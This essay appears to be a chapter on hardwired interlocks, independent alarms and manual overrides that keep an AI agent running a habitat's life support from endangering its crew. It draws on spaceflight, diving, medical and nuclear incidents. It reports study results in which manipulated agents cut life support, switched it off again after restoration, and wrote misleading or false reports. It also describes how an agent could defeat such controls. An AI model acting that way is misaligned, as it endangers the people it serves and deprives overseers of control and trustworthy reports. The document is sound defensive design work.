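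The current international rules are in the *International Code of Safety for Diving Operations, 2023* (2023) from IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency. They took effect on 1 January 2024, according to ABS's *2023 International Code of Safety for Diving Operations*. They call for interlocks on toilets that discharge to the outside, and for interlocks to prevent the accidental release of a bell, or of the survival craft in which divers escape, while the trunk is under pressure. The code also says that no single inadvertent act should threaten anyone's life, and it does not accept a probability estimate as a safeguard without suitable industry data. No such data exist for AI agents, so a habitat designer who followed this rule would have to fit the interlock.

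### Relays and loss of power

Many hazards produce no pressure that could operate an interlock, so their interlocks have to be electrical. A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current in the coil pulls the contacts one way, and a spring returns them when the current stops. Two contacts in series pass current only if both are closed, while two in parallel pass it if either is closed. With enough contacts, a designer can build quite complicated rules without software.

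If an airlock's vent valve needs power to open, the wire to the valve can run through three switches in series. The inner hatch presses the first when it shuts, the latch presses the second, and a crew member turns the third with a key. Even if the agent orders the valve open, no current will reach it until the hatch is latched and someone has turned the key.

The designer also has to choose what happens when the power fails. If acting by mistake would do little harm, the circuit should act on loss of power, as the chemical plant's feed valve does. If acting by mistake could kill, as with the Nerpa's firefighting gas, the circuit should act only when it receives power. A broken wire would then disable it without warning, so fire protection engineers constantly pass a current through the wire, too weak to release the gas, and have an alarm sound if the current stops.

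Adding a second unit can't replace this choice. A 2023 NASA bulletin discusses the explosive charges that destroy a rocket if it veers off course. Manufacturers had designed commercial units for rockets without crews, and had concentrated on making sure the charges would fire. A second unit makes firing more certain, but it doesn't stop either unit from going off by accident beneath a crew. NASA therefore requires inhibits inside each unit that still hold after any two faults, and recommends monitoring them. Without monitoring, one inhibit can fail unnoticed and the next failure sets off the charges. The cabin's vent valve has the same problem, and a lamp showing the state of each contact would help to solve it.

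Relays also wear out. A typical one might survive 100,000 operations under load, and an agent that switched it once a second would reach that limit in about 28 hours. An interlock relay should therefore respond to the condition of the air or the hatch, never to the agent's commands.

The vacuum cut-out on a diesel submarine is a good example of a switch that responds to the air. A submarine running its engines just below the surface draws air through a mast, and a valve at the top shuts when a wave covers it. The engines then take their air from inside the boat. An engine drawing one cubic metre a second would lower the pressure in a 1,000-cubic-metre boat by about 6 per cent in a minute. The cut-out is a pressure switch that stops the engines if the pressure drops too far, whether the valve shut because of a wave, a fault or an order. In 2003 all 70 people aboard the Chinese submarine 361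 died. A common explanation, which the Chinese government has not confirmed, is that the engines kept running after their air supply had closed.

### Two sensors out of three

A single sensor can fail to react to danger or react when there is none. If the interlock trips when either of two sensors reacts, it misses fewer dangers but has more false trips. Requiring both to react has the opposite effect. With three sensors, a designer can require any two to agree by using six relay contacts in three pairs: A with B, B with C, and A with C. The contacts within each pair are wired in series, and the three pairs are wired in parallel.

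Using the notation from the risk calculation, the probability of failure on demand for two out of three is approximately

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2

The table uses the earlier figures of 2 hidden failures per million hours, yearly tests and a 5 per cent common-cause share. It is also based on the assumptions that each sensor gives a false alarm once every five years, repairs take three days, and 5 per cent of false alarms affect all the sensors at once.

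| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.009 | Once in 5 years |
| Either of two | 0.0005 | Once in 2.6 years |
| Both of two | 0.017 | Once in about 90 years |
| Any two of three | 0.0007 | Once in about 85 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is the best all-round choice, but not every function needs it. Starting a scrubber fan by mistake wastes only a little electricity, so a signal from either of two sensors is enough to start it. Cutting off the cabin's oxygen by mistake is dangerous, but so is failing to cut it off in a fire, which justifies a third sensor.

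### Apollo 13's thermostat

An interlock can also fail under conditions it wasn't built for. Each oxygen tank on Apollo 13 had a heater with thermostat switches to cut the current at about 27 °C. The switches suited the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. The specification later changed so that the heaters could also run on the launch site's 65-volt supply, but the manufacturer kept the old switches, and nobody tested whether they would open under load at the higher voltage.

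In March 1970, one of Apollo 13's oxygen tanks would not empty normally after a test, so the ground crew ran its heaters for about eight hours to boil off the oxygen. When the thermostat switches began to open, the current arced across the gap and welded the contacts together. The heaters stayed on, and part of the tank probably reached more than 500 °C. The ground crew's gauge read no higher than about 30 °C, so it did not show the overheating. The heat ruined the insulation on wires inside the tank. Two weeks later, on the way to the Moon, those wires sparked when the astronauts switched on the tank's fan, and the tank burst. The astronauts survived by using the lunar lander as a lifeboat.

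The ground crew welded the switches by accident. An agent that can raise the voltage of a power supply could weld a relay the same way, so the supply needs a fixed upper limit that the relay can handle. The gauge also needs to read above the normal range, or it can't show that the interlock has failed.

### The anaesthesia machine's oxygen link

Anaesthetists often mix oxygen with nitrous oxide, which dulls pain but can't sustain life. The review *Patient Safety in Anesthesiology* (2024) notes that faulty lines, connectors and equipment design sometimes left too little oxygen in the mixture, with tragic consequences.

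One widely used remedy, the Link-25, joins the control valves for the two gases with a chain, much like a bicycle's. The sprocket on the oxygen valve has about twice as many teeth as the one on the nitrous oxide valve, so two turns of the nitrous oxide knob produce one turn of the oxygen knob. The gases also reach their valves at different pressures, and together these features limit nitrous oxide to about three times the flow of oxygen. The oxygen share of the mixture therefore can't fall below about

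1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

If the anaesthetist turns the nitrous oxide up past this limit, the chain pulls the oxygen valve open. Turning down the oxygen also lowers the nitrous oxide.

The link controls the ratio between two valves, which is not quite the same as the oxygen the patient receives. If the machine adds four litres of helium a minute to one litre of oxygen and three of nitrous oxide, the patient gets 12.5 per cent oxygen even though the link is working perfectly. If the oxygen pipe contains another gas, the link guarantees at least 25 per cent of that gas instead. Many machines also have a valve that shuts off nitrous oxide when the pressure in the oxygen pipe fails, but the wrong gas at normal pressure keeps that valve open.

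Hospitals try to prevent gas mix-ups with connectors that fit only one kind of outlet. *Failure of a “foolproof” pin-index medical pipeline system* (Ishimura, Ikuta and Yamamoto, 2016) describes Japanese connectors whose pins sit at 180 degrees for oxygen and 135 degrees for nitrous oxide, so a hose for one will not fit the socket for the other. NASA's *JSC Design and Procedural Standards* (2015) also has an entry on preventing the interchange of fluid service lines.

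At Ishimura and colleagues' hospital, the metal part of each gas outlet had holes for every gas, and only a plastic cover restricted it to one. During a morning check, an anaesthetist found that the cover on an oxygen outlet was missing. The operating room was eight months old, and nobody could say when the cover had come off. Ishimura and colleagues report that a pull of about 29 newtons, the weight of three kilograms, was enough to dislodge a cover. The maker had tested the outlet's durability by connecting and disconnecting hoses 10,000 times, but the required tests did not include a missing cover. After the incident, the maker made the metal part specific to one gas as well.

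Even a perfect connector can't detect a mistake in the pipes behind the wall. *Lethal nitrous oxide (N2O) intoxication during surgery* (Cioffi, Cecannecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a 72-year-old man having minor vascular surgery under local anaesthetic in a newly renovated room. About 15 minutes after the first incision he became agitated and lost consciousness, and his blood oxygen saturation fell as low as 35 per cent. He died about 17 hours after the operation. Someone had swapped two gas lines, so his mask delivered pure nitrous oxide whatever the staff set on the mixer. The mixer was a separate device, not part of an anaesthesia machine with a chain link, but a chain link would not have detected the swap either. Cioffi and colleagues also cite eight deaths in a new cardiac unit where nitrous oxide came out of the oxygen lines.

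An oxygen sensor in the breathing tube can detect all these faults because it measures the gas that the patient is about to inhale. *Transient oxygen-rich air from air outlets* (Suzuki, Otsuka and colleagues, 2018) describes a machine on which the measured oxygen sometimes rose far above what the flow readings could explain, because oxygen had contaminated the hospital's piped air. A pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger, is a more direct check because it measures the oxygen that has reached the patient's blood, as the 2026 review *Pulse Oximetry* explains. It reacts later than the sensor, because oxygen in the lungs and blood has to run low first.

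An interlock should therefore measure the hazard itself, as early as a sensor can detect it. In the cabin, a switch that detects whether the scrubber has power is like the chain link, because a scrubber can have power and still remove nothing if its absorbing bed is full or somebody has blocked the duct.

### The ventilator's valves

A ventilator's software normally ends a breath when the pressure reaches a limit the doctor set. If the pressure keeps rising, a separate mechanical valve opens, often at around 100 centimetres of water. Lungs can be injured at much lower pressures, so the valve prevents the worst outcome but doesn't make every lower setting safe. Designers set it high because a patient with stiff lungs may briefly need high pressure.

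Pressure can rise for reasons unrelated to the software. *Unexpected abnormal positive pressure due to misconnection of excess gas tube* (Kitaura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which pressure built up uncontrollably soon after a patient's ventilation began. Staff had used the machine's automatic check during set-up, but an anaesthetist then had to find the misconnected tube by inspection. A relief valve that vented through the same tube might not have helped, so the valve needs its own outlet.

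The anti-asphyxia valve lets a patient breathe room air if the ventilator stops delivering flow. In one common design, an electromagnet holds the valve shut while the ventilator has power, and a spring opens it if the power fails. Some face masks use a flap that the incoming air holds shut. Neither version helps a paralysed patient, who needs somebody to squeeze a breathing bag at once. The electromagnetic valve also stays shut if the power is on but the controller is giving the wrong commands, which is how an AI agent is likely to fail.

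### A hardwired minimum for the cabin

A hardwired minimum is a physical arrangement that keeps a must-work function at a survivable level whatever the controller commands. In the 90-cubic-metre cabin, the first part can be a switch that trips when carbon dioxide reaches 0.8 kPa. If the agent stops the scrubbers when the level is 0.27 kPa, the switch trips after about five hours, leaving the crew 11 hours before the gas reaches NASA's one-hour emergency limit of 2 kPa.

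The carbon dioxide switch needs a sensor because the gas's concentration can't move a spring directly. A suitable sensor shines infrared light through a small chamber of cabin air. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the light, a detector converts the rest to a voltage, and a simple circuit compares that voltage with a fixed one. The circuit keeps a relay energised while carbon dioxide stays below 0.8 kPa. The relay releases and starts the scrubber if the level passes that limit, the lamp burns out, dirt covers the window or a wire breaks. Most sensors on sale contain a small processor, so the designer has to specify one that doesn't.

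When the relay releases, its contacts connect the fan and scrubber straight to the power supply, bypassing the switch that the agent controls. They also disconnect the agent's speed signal and substitute a fixed one. Otherwise, the agent could stop the fan by setting its speed to zero, even with the power on. The dampers in the air ducts lose power at the same moment, and springs push them open. The relay stays released until a person in the cabin resets it.

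The flow that the fan needs follows from the rate at which people exhale. The level settles where the scrubber removes carbon dioxide as fast as four people produce it:

p = nRT / (ηQ)

Here *Q* is the air flow and *η* is the fraction of carbon dioxide that the scrubber removes on each pass. The four people produce 3.9 moles an hour, so *nRT* is about 9,700 pascal cubic metres an hour. If the scrubber removes 80 per cent, a flow of 30 cubic metres an hour (about eight litres a second) holds the cabin at 0.4 kPa, NASA's everyday limit. A small blower can deliver that flow. If everyone works hard enough to double their carbon dioxide output, the level settles at 0.8 kPa.

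Restoring power may not be enough to restart the scrubber. Wieland describes the American one on the International Space Station as having four beds, two that dry the air and two that trap carbon dioxide and release it to space when heated and exposed to vacuum. Valves have to switch the beds at the right times. If they stop, the bed in use fills up and the fan blows air through it without removing carbon dioxide. If they open in the wrong order, they could vent cabin air to space. The hardwired minimum therefore needs its own fixed valve cycle, perhaps driven by a motor turning a shaft with cams, as in an old washing machine.

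The backup scrubber can be simpler than the main one. The Mercury capsules of the 1960s used canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide by a chemical reaction and needs only a flow of air. A kilogram of lithium hydroxide can absorb at most 0.92 kilograms of the gas, so four people would use up at least 4.5 kilograms of it a day.

### Testing it against an agent's commands

Designers can use a list of commands that real agents sent in Habdank's lunar habitat. The table shows some of these commands alongside the carbon dioxide switch.

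| Command | Response of the carbon dioxide switch | What else the cabin needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero power to the carbon dioxide removal units | Restores them in about five hours | Nothing |
| Switching the units off again after restoring them | Keeps them on once it has tripped | Nothing |
| Ventilation between compartments off | None, if the sensor is where the air is still good | An airflow switch in each duct |
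| Zero power to the oxygen generator | None | An oxygen switch that opens a tank |
| Oxygen distribution or pressure control off | None | The same oxygen switch, with an outlet in each compartment |
| Water processing off | None | Several days' stored water |

The switch deals with the command that the attacker wanted most, but it leaves serious gaps. In the episode with the ventilation off, carbon dioxide reached 3.6 kPa, nearly twice NASA's one-hour limit. In the episode with the oxygen pressure control off, oxygen fell to about 11 kPa, low enough to impair people's judgement. Such commands usually accompanied a shutdown of the three main units, but in 20 of the 627 episodes in which the agent faced an attack, they occurred without one.

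The better way to close these gaps is to measure each item on the list of what people need, in the places where the people are. Adding a relay for each item of equipment would work poorly. In 27 episodes the air drifted slightly outside its normal range although the agent had switched nothing off. An interlock that blocked only zero-power commands would not have acted in those episodes, and it would also let an agent turn a scrubber down to 1 per cent.

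A lightweight vane in a ventilation duct can hold a switch open while air is moving. If the air stops, the vane drops and the switch immediately connects the fan to power. The speed matters when someone is asleep in a closed compartment.

Oxygen is harder to handle. A mechanical regulator could add oxygen whenever the total pressure fell, which in a sealed cabin would replace what the crew breathed. But if an agent let in nitrogen, the total pressure would stay up while the oxygen fell, and the regulator would never open. The regulator has the same weakness as the anaesthesia link, because it measures pressure when the hazard is too little oxygen. An electrochemical oxygen cell is better because it produces a current in proportion to the oxygen around it and can work without a processor.

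The cell's current falls as it ages, so a worn-out cell would make the circuit add unneeded oxygen. A narrow fixed opening in the line limits how fast the oxygen can build up. If the opening passes only the 0.14 kilograms an hour that the crew use, adding this flow to the normal supply raises the oxygen by about 0.12 kPa an hour. The level would take about 19 hours to rise from 18.7 to 21 kPa, where the fire risk becomes a concern. That gives the crew time to notice and shut a valve.

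The extended minimum still protects only against the conditions its switches measure. For example, an agent could overheat a motor until its insulation gave off poisonous fumes, and none of these switches would react. A thermal cut-out on the motor would react, but the designer would have to foresee the hazard and fit one.

### What the hardware costs

False trips of the scrubber interlock do little harm, but they use electricity and make noise. In Habdank's runs without an attack, carbon dioxide reached as much as 1.67 per cent, or 0.9 kPa, so a switch set at 0.8 kPa would have tripped when nothing was wrong. Either the threshold or the habitat would have to change. Noise can be a bigger problem than electricity. Wieland records that Apollo crews found their cabin fans so loud that they ran them only for short periods while awake. If a fan that nobody can switch off keeps people awake, they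 will probably find a way to disconnect it, so the safety design should include a quiet fan.

Rigidity is a more serious drawback, because a fixed device keeps doing the same thing when the situation changes. In January 1967, fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a test on the ground. The capsule's inner hatch opened inwards, and the pressure inside held it shut. Three astronauts died, and NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened quickly and outwards.

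Two North Sea accidents show how hard it can be to prevent a diving bell's weight from dropping by accident while still letting the divers drop it in an emergency. In 1974 a bell under the rig Drill Master accidentally dropped the weight that kept it down. It shot up from 98 metres with its door open, and both divers died. In 1978 an anchor chain cut the wires of another bell, working from the ship Star Canopus, and it sank to the seabed. Its two divers needed to drop the weight to float up, but locking pins held it in place. The pins were on the outside, and the divers couldn't get out to remove them because the bell was resting on its door. Both died. A pin that stops accidental release needs a way for the people inside to remove it.

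The hardwired minimum keeps the cabin fans running, which is dangerous in a fire because fans feed the flames and spread smoke. Smoke detectors should therefore be able to cut the fans through their own relay contacts, with a clockwork timer that restarts the fans after perhaps half an hour unless a person intervenes. In that time, carbon dioxide rises by only about 0.05 kPa in the open cabin, and by 0.4 kPa in a closed sleeping compartment. An agent that could make something smoke could still stop the fans, but only for half an hour and with an alarm sounding.

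If the interlock's carbon dioxide threshold has to change, a person should change it by turning a screw inside the cabin, and the agent should not be able to adjust it. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025), in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, compare low-level spacecraft control to reflexes, which react to a departure from a set point without involving the brain. They note that the body also relaxes some reflexes when circumstances change, as when it lets blood pressure stay high during exercise. An agent with the same power over the interlock could raise the threshold to 5 kPa, and the hardwired minimum would no longer protect anyone.

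Relays, sensors and switches for the whole cabin would weigh perhaps only a few kilograms. Consumables weigh much more, and ten days of lithium hydroxide would weigh at least 45 kilograms without the canisters. Extra parts also add faults and work for the crew, and an oxygen switch added to prevent suffocation creates a new fire risk. On a spacecraft, the designer may do better to carry three days of lithium hydroxide and a spare fan than ten days and no spare, since a broken fan was a greater danger than the agent in the risk calculation.

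## Giving people an override that does not pass through the computer

When an agent causes a danger that the hardwired minimum doesn't cover, somebody in the cabin has to take over. Most machines have a control marked "manual" or "stop" for this purpose, but its effect depends on what it is wired to.

### Requests, disconnects and direct controls

Many overrides, such as a "fan on" button on a touchscreen, are only requests to the software. An ordinary controller nearly always carries out the request, but a language model treats it as more text to weigh against everything else it has read. If a planted message has led the model to conclude that the crew are in a drill, it may acknowledge the request and leave the fan off.

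A disconnect works without the agent's cooperation because it breaks the wires that carry the agent's commands, but the equipment may not then move to a safe position. On the Space Shuttle, the oxygen supply valves stayed where they were if they lost power, while the valves linking the two oxygen systems closed, according to United Space Alliance's training manual *Environmental Control and Life Support System* (2006). After a power loss, the indicator beside a supply valve's switch showed "closed" even if the valve was open. If an agent shuts a valve that stays in place without power, the valve will still be shut after the crew disconnect the agent.

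A direct control lets a person move the valve or power the motor without any computer in between. The Shuttle had a panel of hand-operated gas valves, each mounted directly behind its own toggle. But the panel was on the ceiling of the toilet compartment, and United Space Alliance admits that the diagram printed on it was hard to understand.

| Override | Version for the cabin's scrubber fan | What it still depends on |
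|---|---|---|
| Request | A "fan on" button on the agent's screen | The computer, its power and network, and an agent that obeys |
| Disconnect | A switch that cuts the agent's control wires | Something else that will run the fan |
| Direct control | A wall switch that connects the fan to a battery | A working fan, a charged battery and a person who can reach the switch |

The wall switch should also disconnect the agent's controls until a person turns it back. Otherwise the agent could keep undoing what the crew does. In Habdank's lunar habitat, agents that had restored life support often switched it off again, and a person who has gone back to sleep can't keep correcting them.

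### NASA's override rule

In section 4.4.2 of its 2023 standard for crewed spacecraft, NASA requires that the crew be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The standard defines manual control as the ability to bypass automation and exert direct control.

For steering, the standard requires at a minimum that the crew be able to bypass the automatic guidance and send commands directly to the flight control system. Choosing among options that the automation presents does not count as manual control. On a modern spacecraft, those commands would normally still pass through a computer, though a simpler one. NASA considers a separate flight control system the most robust solution. For other equipment, each programme decides how to provide the override, so a habitat designer who wants a hardwired one has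 to require more than NASA does.

In mid-2026, catalogues still listed NASA's December 2023 edition as current, and the agency's software handbook gave no later version of the rule. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) repeats the rule almost word for word for missions beyond low Earth orbit.

NASA requires that astronauts be able to fly its new Moon landers by hand, and it disagrees with SpaceX about whether the company's Starship lander meets this requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA's tracking showed the problem getting worse. The agency's inspector general warned that automation could become the only way to land if the two sides did not agree before a major design review. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering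 NASA’s Return to the Moon* also lists the disagreement among the gaps in crew safety.

NASA had waived the requirement for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, but by then the company had flown the cargo version for years. A supplier of an AI agent might cite a long record without accidents to request a similar waiver, but an update to the model could make that record irrelevant.

### Reactors, submarines, hospitals and burning buildings

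The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for more separation than NASA does. Under its 1993 policy on digital safety systems, a control room needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and "diverse", meaning unlikely to fail for the same reason. The controls must let an operator start a whole safety function without setting each valve and pump. In 2023 the commission revised the policy to allow alternatives based on risk analysis. For a habitat, the older version is the better one to follow, because a risk analysis would need a failure rate for the AI agent and nobody has a credible one.

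A submarine's emergency blow is simpler still and needs no computer. A sailor pulls levers in the control room to send compressed air from storage bottles into the ballast tanks, where it pushes out water until the boat is light enough to rise. The system fails if the air doesn't flow, as probably happened on the USS Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. When the US Navy later tried a long blow on a sister ship at the dock, moisture in the expanding air froze on strainers in the pipes and blocked them within about 30 seconds, a fault that a short test would have missed.

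The equivalent for a ventilator is a self-inflating bag kept beside it. A nurse disconnects the ventilator and squeezes the bag to push air into the patient's lungs. The bag springs back and refills with room air by itself, so it works without electricity or bottled gas. Because it replaces the whole ventilator, it also works when the machine's valves have stuck. However, a trained person has to keep squeezing it, 600 times an hour at ten breaths a minute.

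In large American buildings, firefighters often have a panel that controls the fans and dampers used to manage smoke. The model building code gives the panel's switches priority over every other control point. They can override most automatic devices that would stop a fan to protect the building or its equipment, but they can't override required electrical disconnects. The code also calls for confirmation that equipment has responded, not just that a command was sent.

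The panel is a good model for deciding whose commands take priority, but a weaker one for keeping the override separate from the computer. Many panels send their commands through a fire alarm computer, so they have priority only while that computer's program enforces it. An agent with permission to edit the program could remove that priority. In a habitat, the priority should come from the wiring, for example a switch whose contacts physically disconnect the agent.

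### Soyuz 11 and the 737 MAX

The Soyuz 11 crew died when a valve opened too early, although they had a hand control to close it. The valve was supposed to let in outside air shortly before landing, but on 30 June 1971 the shock of the spacecraft's modules separating knocked it open about 170 kilometres up, and the cabin air escaped. Closing the valve by hand is usually said to have taken about a minute, but people stay alert for perhaps 15 seconds in a near vacuum. Recovery teams reportedly found the valve partly closed, so at least one of the cosmonauts may have understood the problem and run out of time.

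Soviet engineers responded by reducing the crew from three to two, which made room for pressure suits. Suits give the crew more time to act, and providing them can be easier than making a valve faster.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, the manual control was too heavy. On 10 March 2019, the aircraft's software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly moving part of the tail to push the nose down. The pilots followed Boeing's procedure and used the cut-out switches, which disconnected the motor but left that part of the tail where the software had put it. To move it back, they had to turn a wheel connected to it by cables. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn, and the first officer reported that it wasn't working. The flight recorder shows the electric motor working again about two and a half minutes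 after the cut-out, so the crew had evidently reconnected it. The software pushed the nose down once more and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

The wheel would have passed a test at low speed, so designers need to test an override in the worst state the automation could leave behind. A cabin hatch may open easily during an inspection, but even a small pressure difference can hold it shut. The crew would need a small hand valve to equalise the pressure before opening the hatch.

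### Whether a person can act in time

These failures suggest a simple test. An override protects people only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach + time to act < time to harm

The calculation should assume that the person is tired or hurt, since the fittest member of the crew may not be the one who has to act. The time to harm should end when people stop thinking clearly, because someone confused by lack of oxygen may turn the valve the wrong way. US nuclear regulators use a similar comparison when a plant relies on its operators as a backup, and they expect the owner to check the times with real crews.

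Most measurements of how people take over from automation come from driving. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The range matters more to a designer than the average, since the slowest driver needed over ten times as long as the fastest. These drivers were all awake, seated and facing the road, whereas a habitat's occupant may be asleep in another compartment, and grogginess after waking can last for half an hour.

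Long reliance on automation may also make people worse at the job they have to take over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

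People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. A crew who have only ever lived with an agent would be in much the same position as the assisted group.

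Physical skills seem to last better than diagnostic skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* and found that the pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. None of these studies involved life support, but they all support using an override that requires one obvious movement and very little diagnosis.

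The table applies the test to the cabin and the ventilator. The crew are asleep when each cabin failure starts, while a nurse is already in the patient's room. The human times are rough assumptions that a designer should replace with measurements from drills.

| Failure | Time available | Notice | Decide | Reach and act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers stop | 16 hours | 5 hours, with an alarm at 0.8 kPa | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Passes easily |
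| Leak of 1 square centimetre | 37 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Passes, with about half the time to spare |
| Vent valve of 5 centimetres opens | Under 2 minutes | 1 minute | 30 seconds, after drills | 1 minute | Fails |
| Ventilator stops, patient paralysed | About 1 minute | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds, with a bag at the bedside | Passes narrowly |

Training can't make the vent valve safe, so the cabin has to rely on the interlocks that keep it shut. In the ventilator case, the patient may suffer brain damage if the nurse is down the corridor or the bag is in a cupboard. During the leak, the crew spends most of the time working out which section to seal, and a pressure gauge on each side of the hatch could shorten that considerably.

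An injured person can take the longest to reach a control. NASA requires that a crew be able to reach emergency equipment in the time available, without tools, and in pressure suits if they might need them. A reasonable cabin drill would have each occupant operate every override with one hand, in the dark, while wearing a breathing mask.

### When the agent writes the alarms

All the times in the table are measured from an alarm. If the agent generates the alarms, the crew may never be alerted to use their valves and switches, however good these are.

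This can happen without the agent lying. When one of Habdank's Grok 4.6 agents first cut life support, it wrote in its report, "This watch changes the curve." A Grok 4.7 agent reported a shutdown more openly, giving the units' power as zero, but its report began with "Mission funding is off." An engineer might have understood the numbers, but a tired occupant skimming the summary could easily take it for a note about the budget.

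Other reports were wrong. In three of Habdank's episodes, a GPT-5.6 agent described a failed check of the communications feed, but no such check appeared in the record. Errors like these matter even without an attacker. An agent that reports a normal oxygen reading without checking the sensor will be right on most days, and the crew will learn to trust it.

The agent can also influence the crew's decision after an alarm has sounded. Suppose a carbon dioxide alarm wakes the crew, and when they ask the agent what to do, it says that the sensor has been unreliable since Tuesday and they can go back to sleep. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested how readily people accept such guidance. The researchers filled a corridor with artificial smoke and had a robot lead people away from the exit they had come in by. All 26 participants followed it, although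 half had seen the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Some may have suspected that the emergency was staged, but the result gives no reason to expect a sleepy crew to overrule an agent that has usually been right.

A plain instruction card beside the override would help, because the crew could follow it without asking. On the Shuttle, the fire procedures were on a card mounted next to the fire suppression switches. A card for the cabin's carbon dioxide alarm might tell people to turn on the backup scrubber first and find out later whether the alarm was false, since running the scrubber unnecessarily does little harm.

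Even without an AI, a display can mislead people if it shows a command instead of its result. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped through it. The control room lamp went out because the control system had sent the signal to close, so operators thought the valve had shut. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. An AI agent's statement that it has turned on a fan can mislead the crew in the same way. They need a sign that air is moving, and a strip of ribbon on the vent would be enough.

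### The Space Shuttle's independent alarms

The Shuttle's designers kept the most urgent alarms independent of its main computers. According to United Space Alliance's *Caution and Warning* (2008), only hardware could trigger the siren for smoke and the klaxon for a rapid loss of pressure. A second, less urgent class of warnings used a hardware system, with a separate software system as a backup. Software alone handled the least serious alerts.

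The hardware system for the second class had 120 input channels, 98 of them connected directly to sensors rather than through the main computers. It checked each input 80 times a second and sounded a warning if a reading stayed outside its limits for a tenth of a second. A memory chip held the standard limits, and the crew could change these limits with switches on a panel. Mission Control could change the limits for the software alarms by radio, but not the limits for the hardware system. People on the ground could reset the main alarm lights and tone remotely only before launch.

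These restrictions would suit a habitat. An agent could read every alarm and help to diagnose it, but only a person at the panel could change a limit or silence an alarm. The electronics could be simpler than the Shuttle's, which checked its inputs in sequence against stored numbers. The *Apollo Operations Handbook* (1969) describes an older unit in which a voltage beyond a limit tripped a comparator circuit, which lit a lamp and set off a tone.

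The Shuttle's klaxon sounded when cabin pressure fell by more than 0.08 pounds per square inch (0.55 kPa) a minute. In the 90-cubic-metre cabin, a hole of one square centimetre initially lowers the pressure by 0.73 kPa a minute, so the same alarm would sound almost at once. A hole of 0.7 square centimetres would never set it off, but it would bring the crew close to unconsciousness in about an hour and a half.

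A second alarm, based on the pressure itself, would catch the smaller leak. The Shuttle's pressure alarm went off when the pressure had fallen by about 6%, which would take around seven minutes in this case. Even that alarm could fail to go off if a regulator kept replacing the lost air from the tanks. The Shuttle therefore also had alarms for unusually high flows of oxygen and nitrogen. An agent that controls the gas supply could hide a leak in the same way without tampering with any alarm, so the cabin needs a flow alarm too.

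The Shuttle's arrangement had weaknesses that a habitat designer should avoid. The klaxon relied on one sensor. The crew's dedicated pressure and oxygen meters worked without the computer screens but used the same sensors, so a bad sensor could make both readings wrong. The smoke detectors were split into two groups. Once a detector had set off the siren, its group could not sound it again for another fire until somebody pressed reset.

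Too many messages can also hide the important one. *Upgrading the Space Shuttle Caution and Warning System* notes that the Shuttle's fault display often filled with irrelevant messages, which made malfunctions harder to diagnose. An agent can write messages much faster than the Shuttle's software could, and a crew woken by trivial alerts every night will soon ignore them. The agent should have its own sound, as the Shuttle's minor alerts did, and no way to trigger the siren or klaxon.

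For deep-space missions, Bayt requires that alarms reach the crew wherever they are, early enough for them to respond. In the cabin, each sleeping compartment therefore needs a sounder with its own battery.

### When the person is wrong

Human override has caused accidents too. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost coolant. A misleading gauge reading led the operators to think the system was too full, so they sharply cut the flow, and about half of the reactor's core melted. If they had left the pumps alone, the damage would probably have been minor.

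A person can also do the right thing at the wrong moment. In 2014 the co-pilot of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental passenger spacecraft, unlocked its movable tail several seconds too early during a test flight. The force of the air swung the tail up and the craft broke apart, killing him and badly injuring the pilot. American investigators blamed the builder for failing to guard against a single human error. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville demonstrated an emergency surfacing to civilian guests, one of whom helped pull the levers. The system worked, but the submarine came up under a Japanese training ship, the Ehime Maru, killing nine people on board.

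Better agents would strengthen this objection. If an agent diagnoses faults correctly 99 times in 100 and a frightened, half-awake occupant does so 80 times, an occupant who overrules the agent will usually make the emergency worse. But the override exists for the rare occasions when the agent is badly wrong or someone has manipulated it, so average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to provide one. The harm from a mistaken override also depends on what it operates.

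Turning on a scrubber fan by mistake wastes some electricity, so anyone should be able to do it instantly, with one hand. Opening the cabin vent by mistake could kill everybody aboard, so its manual control should leave the hatch and latch switches in the circuit. A person could then override the agent but not the interlock, which would also make it harder for one occupant to harm the others deliberately.

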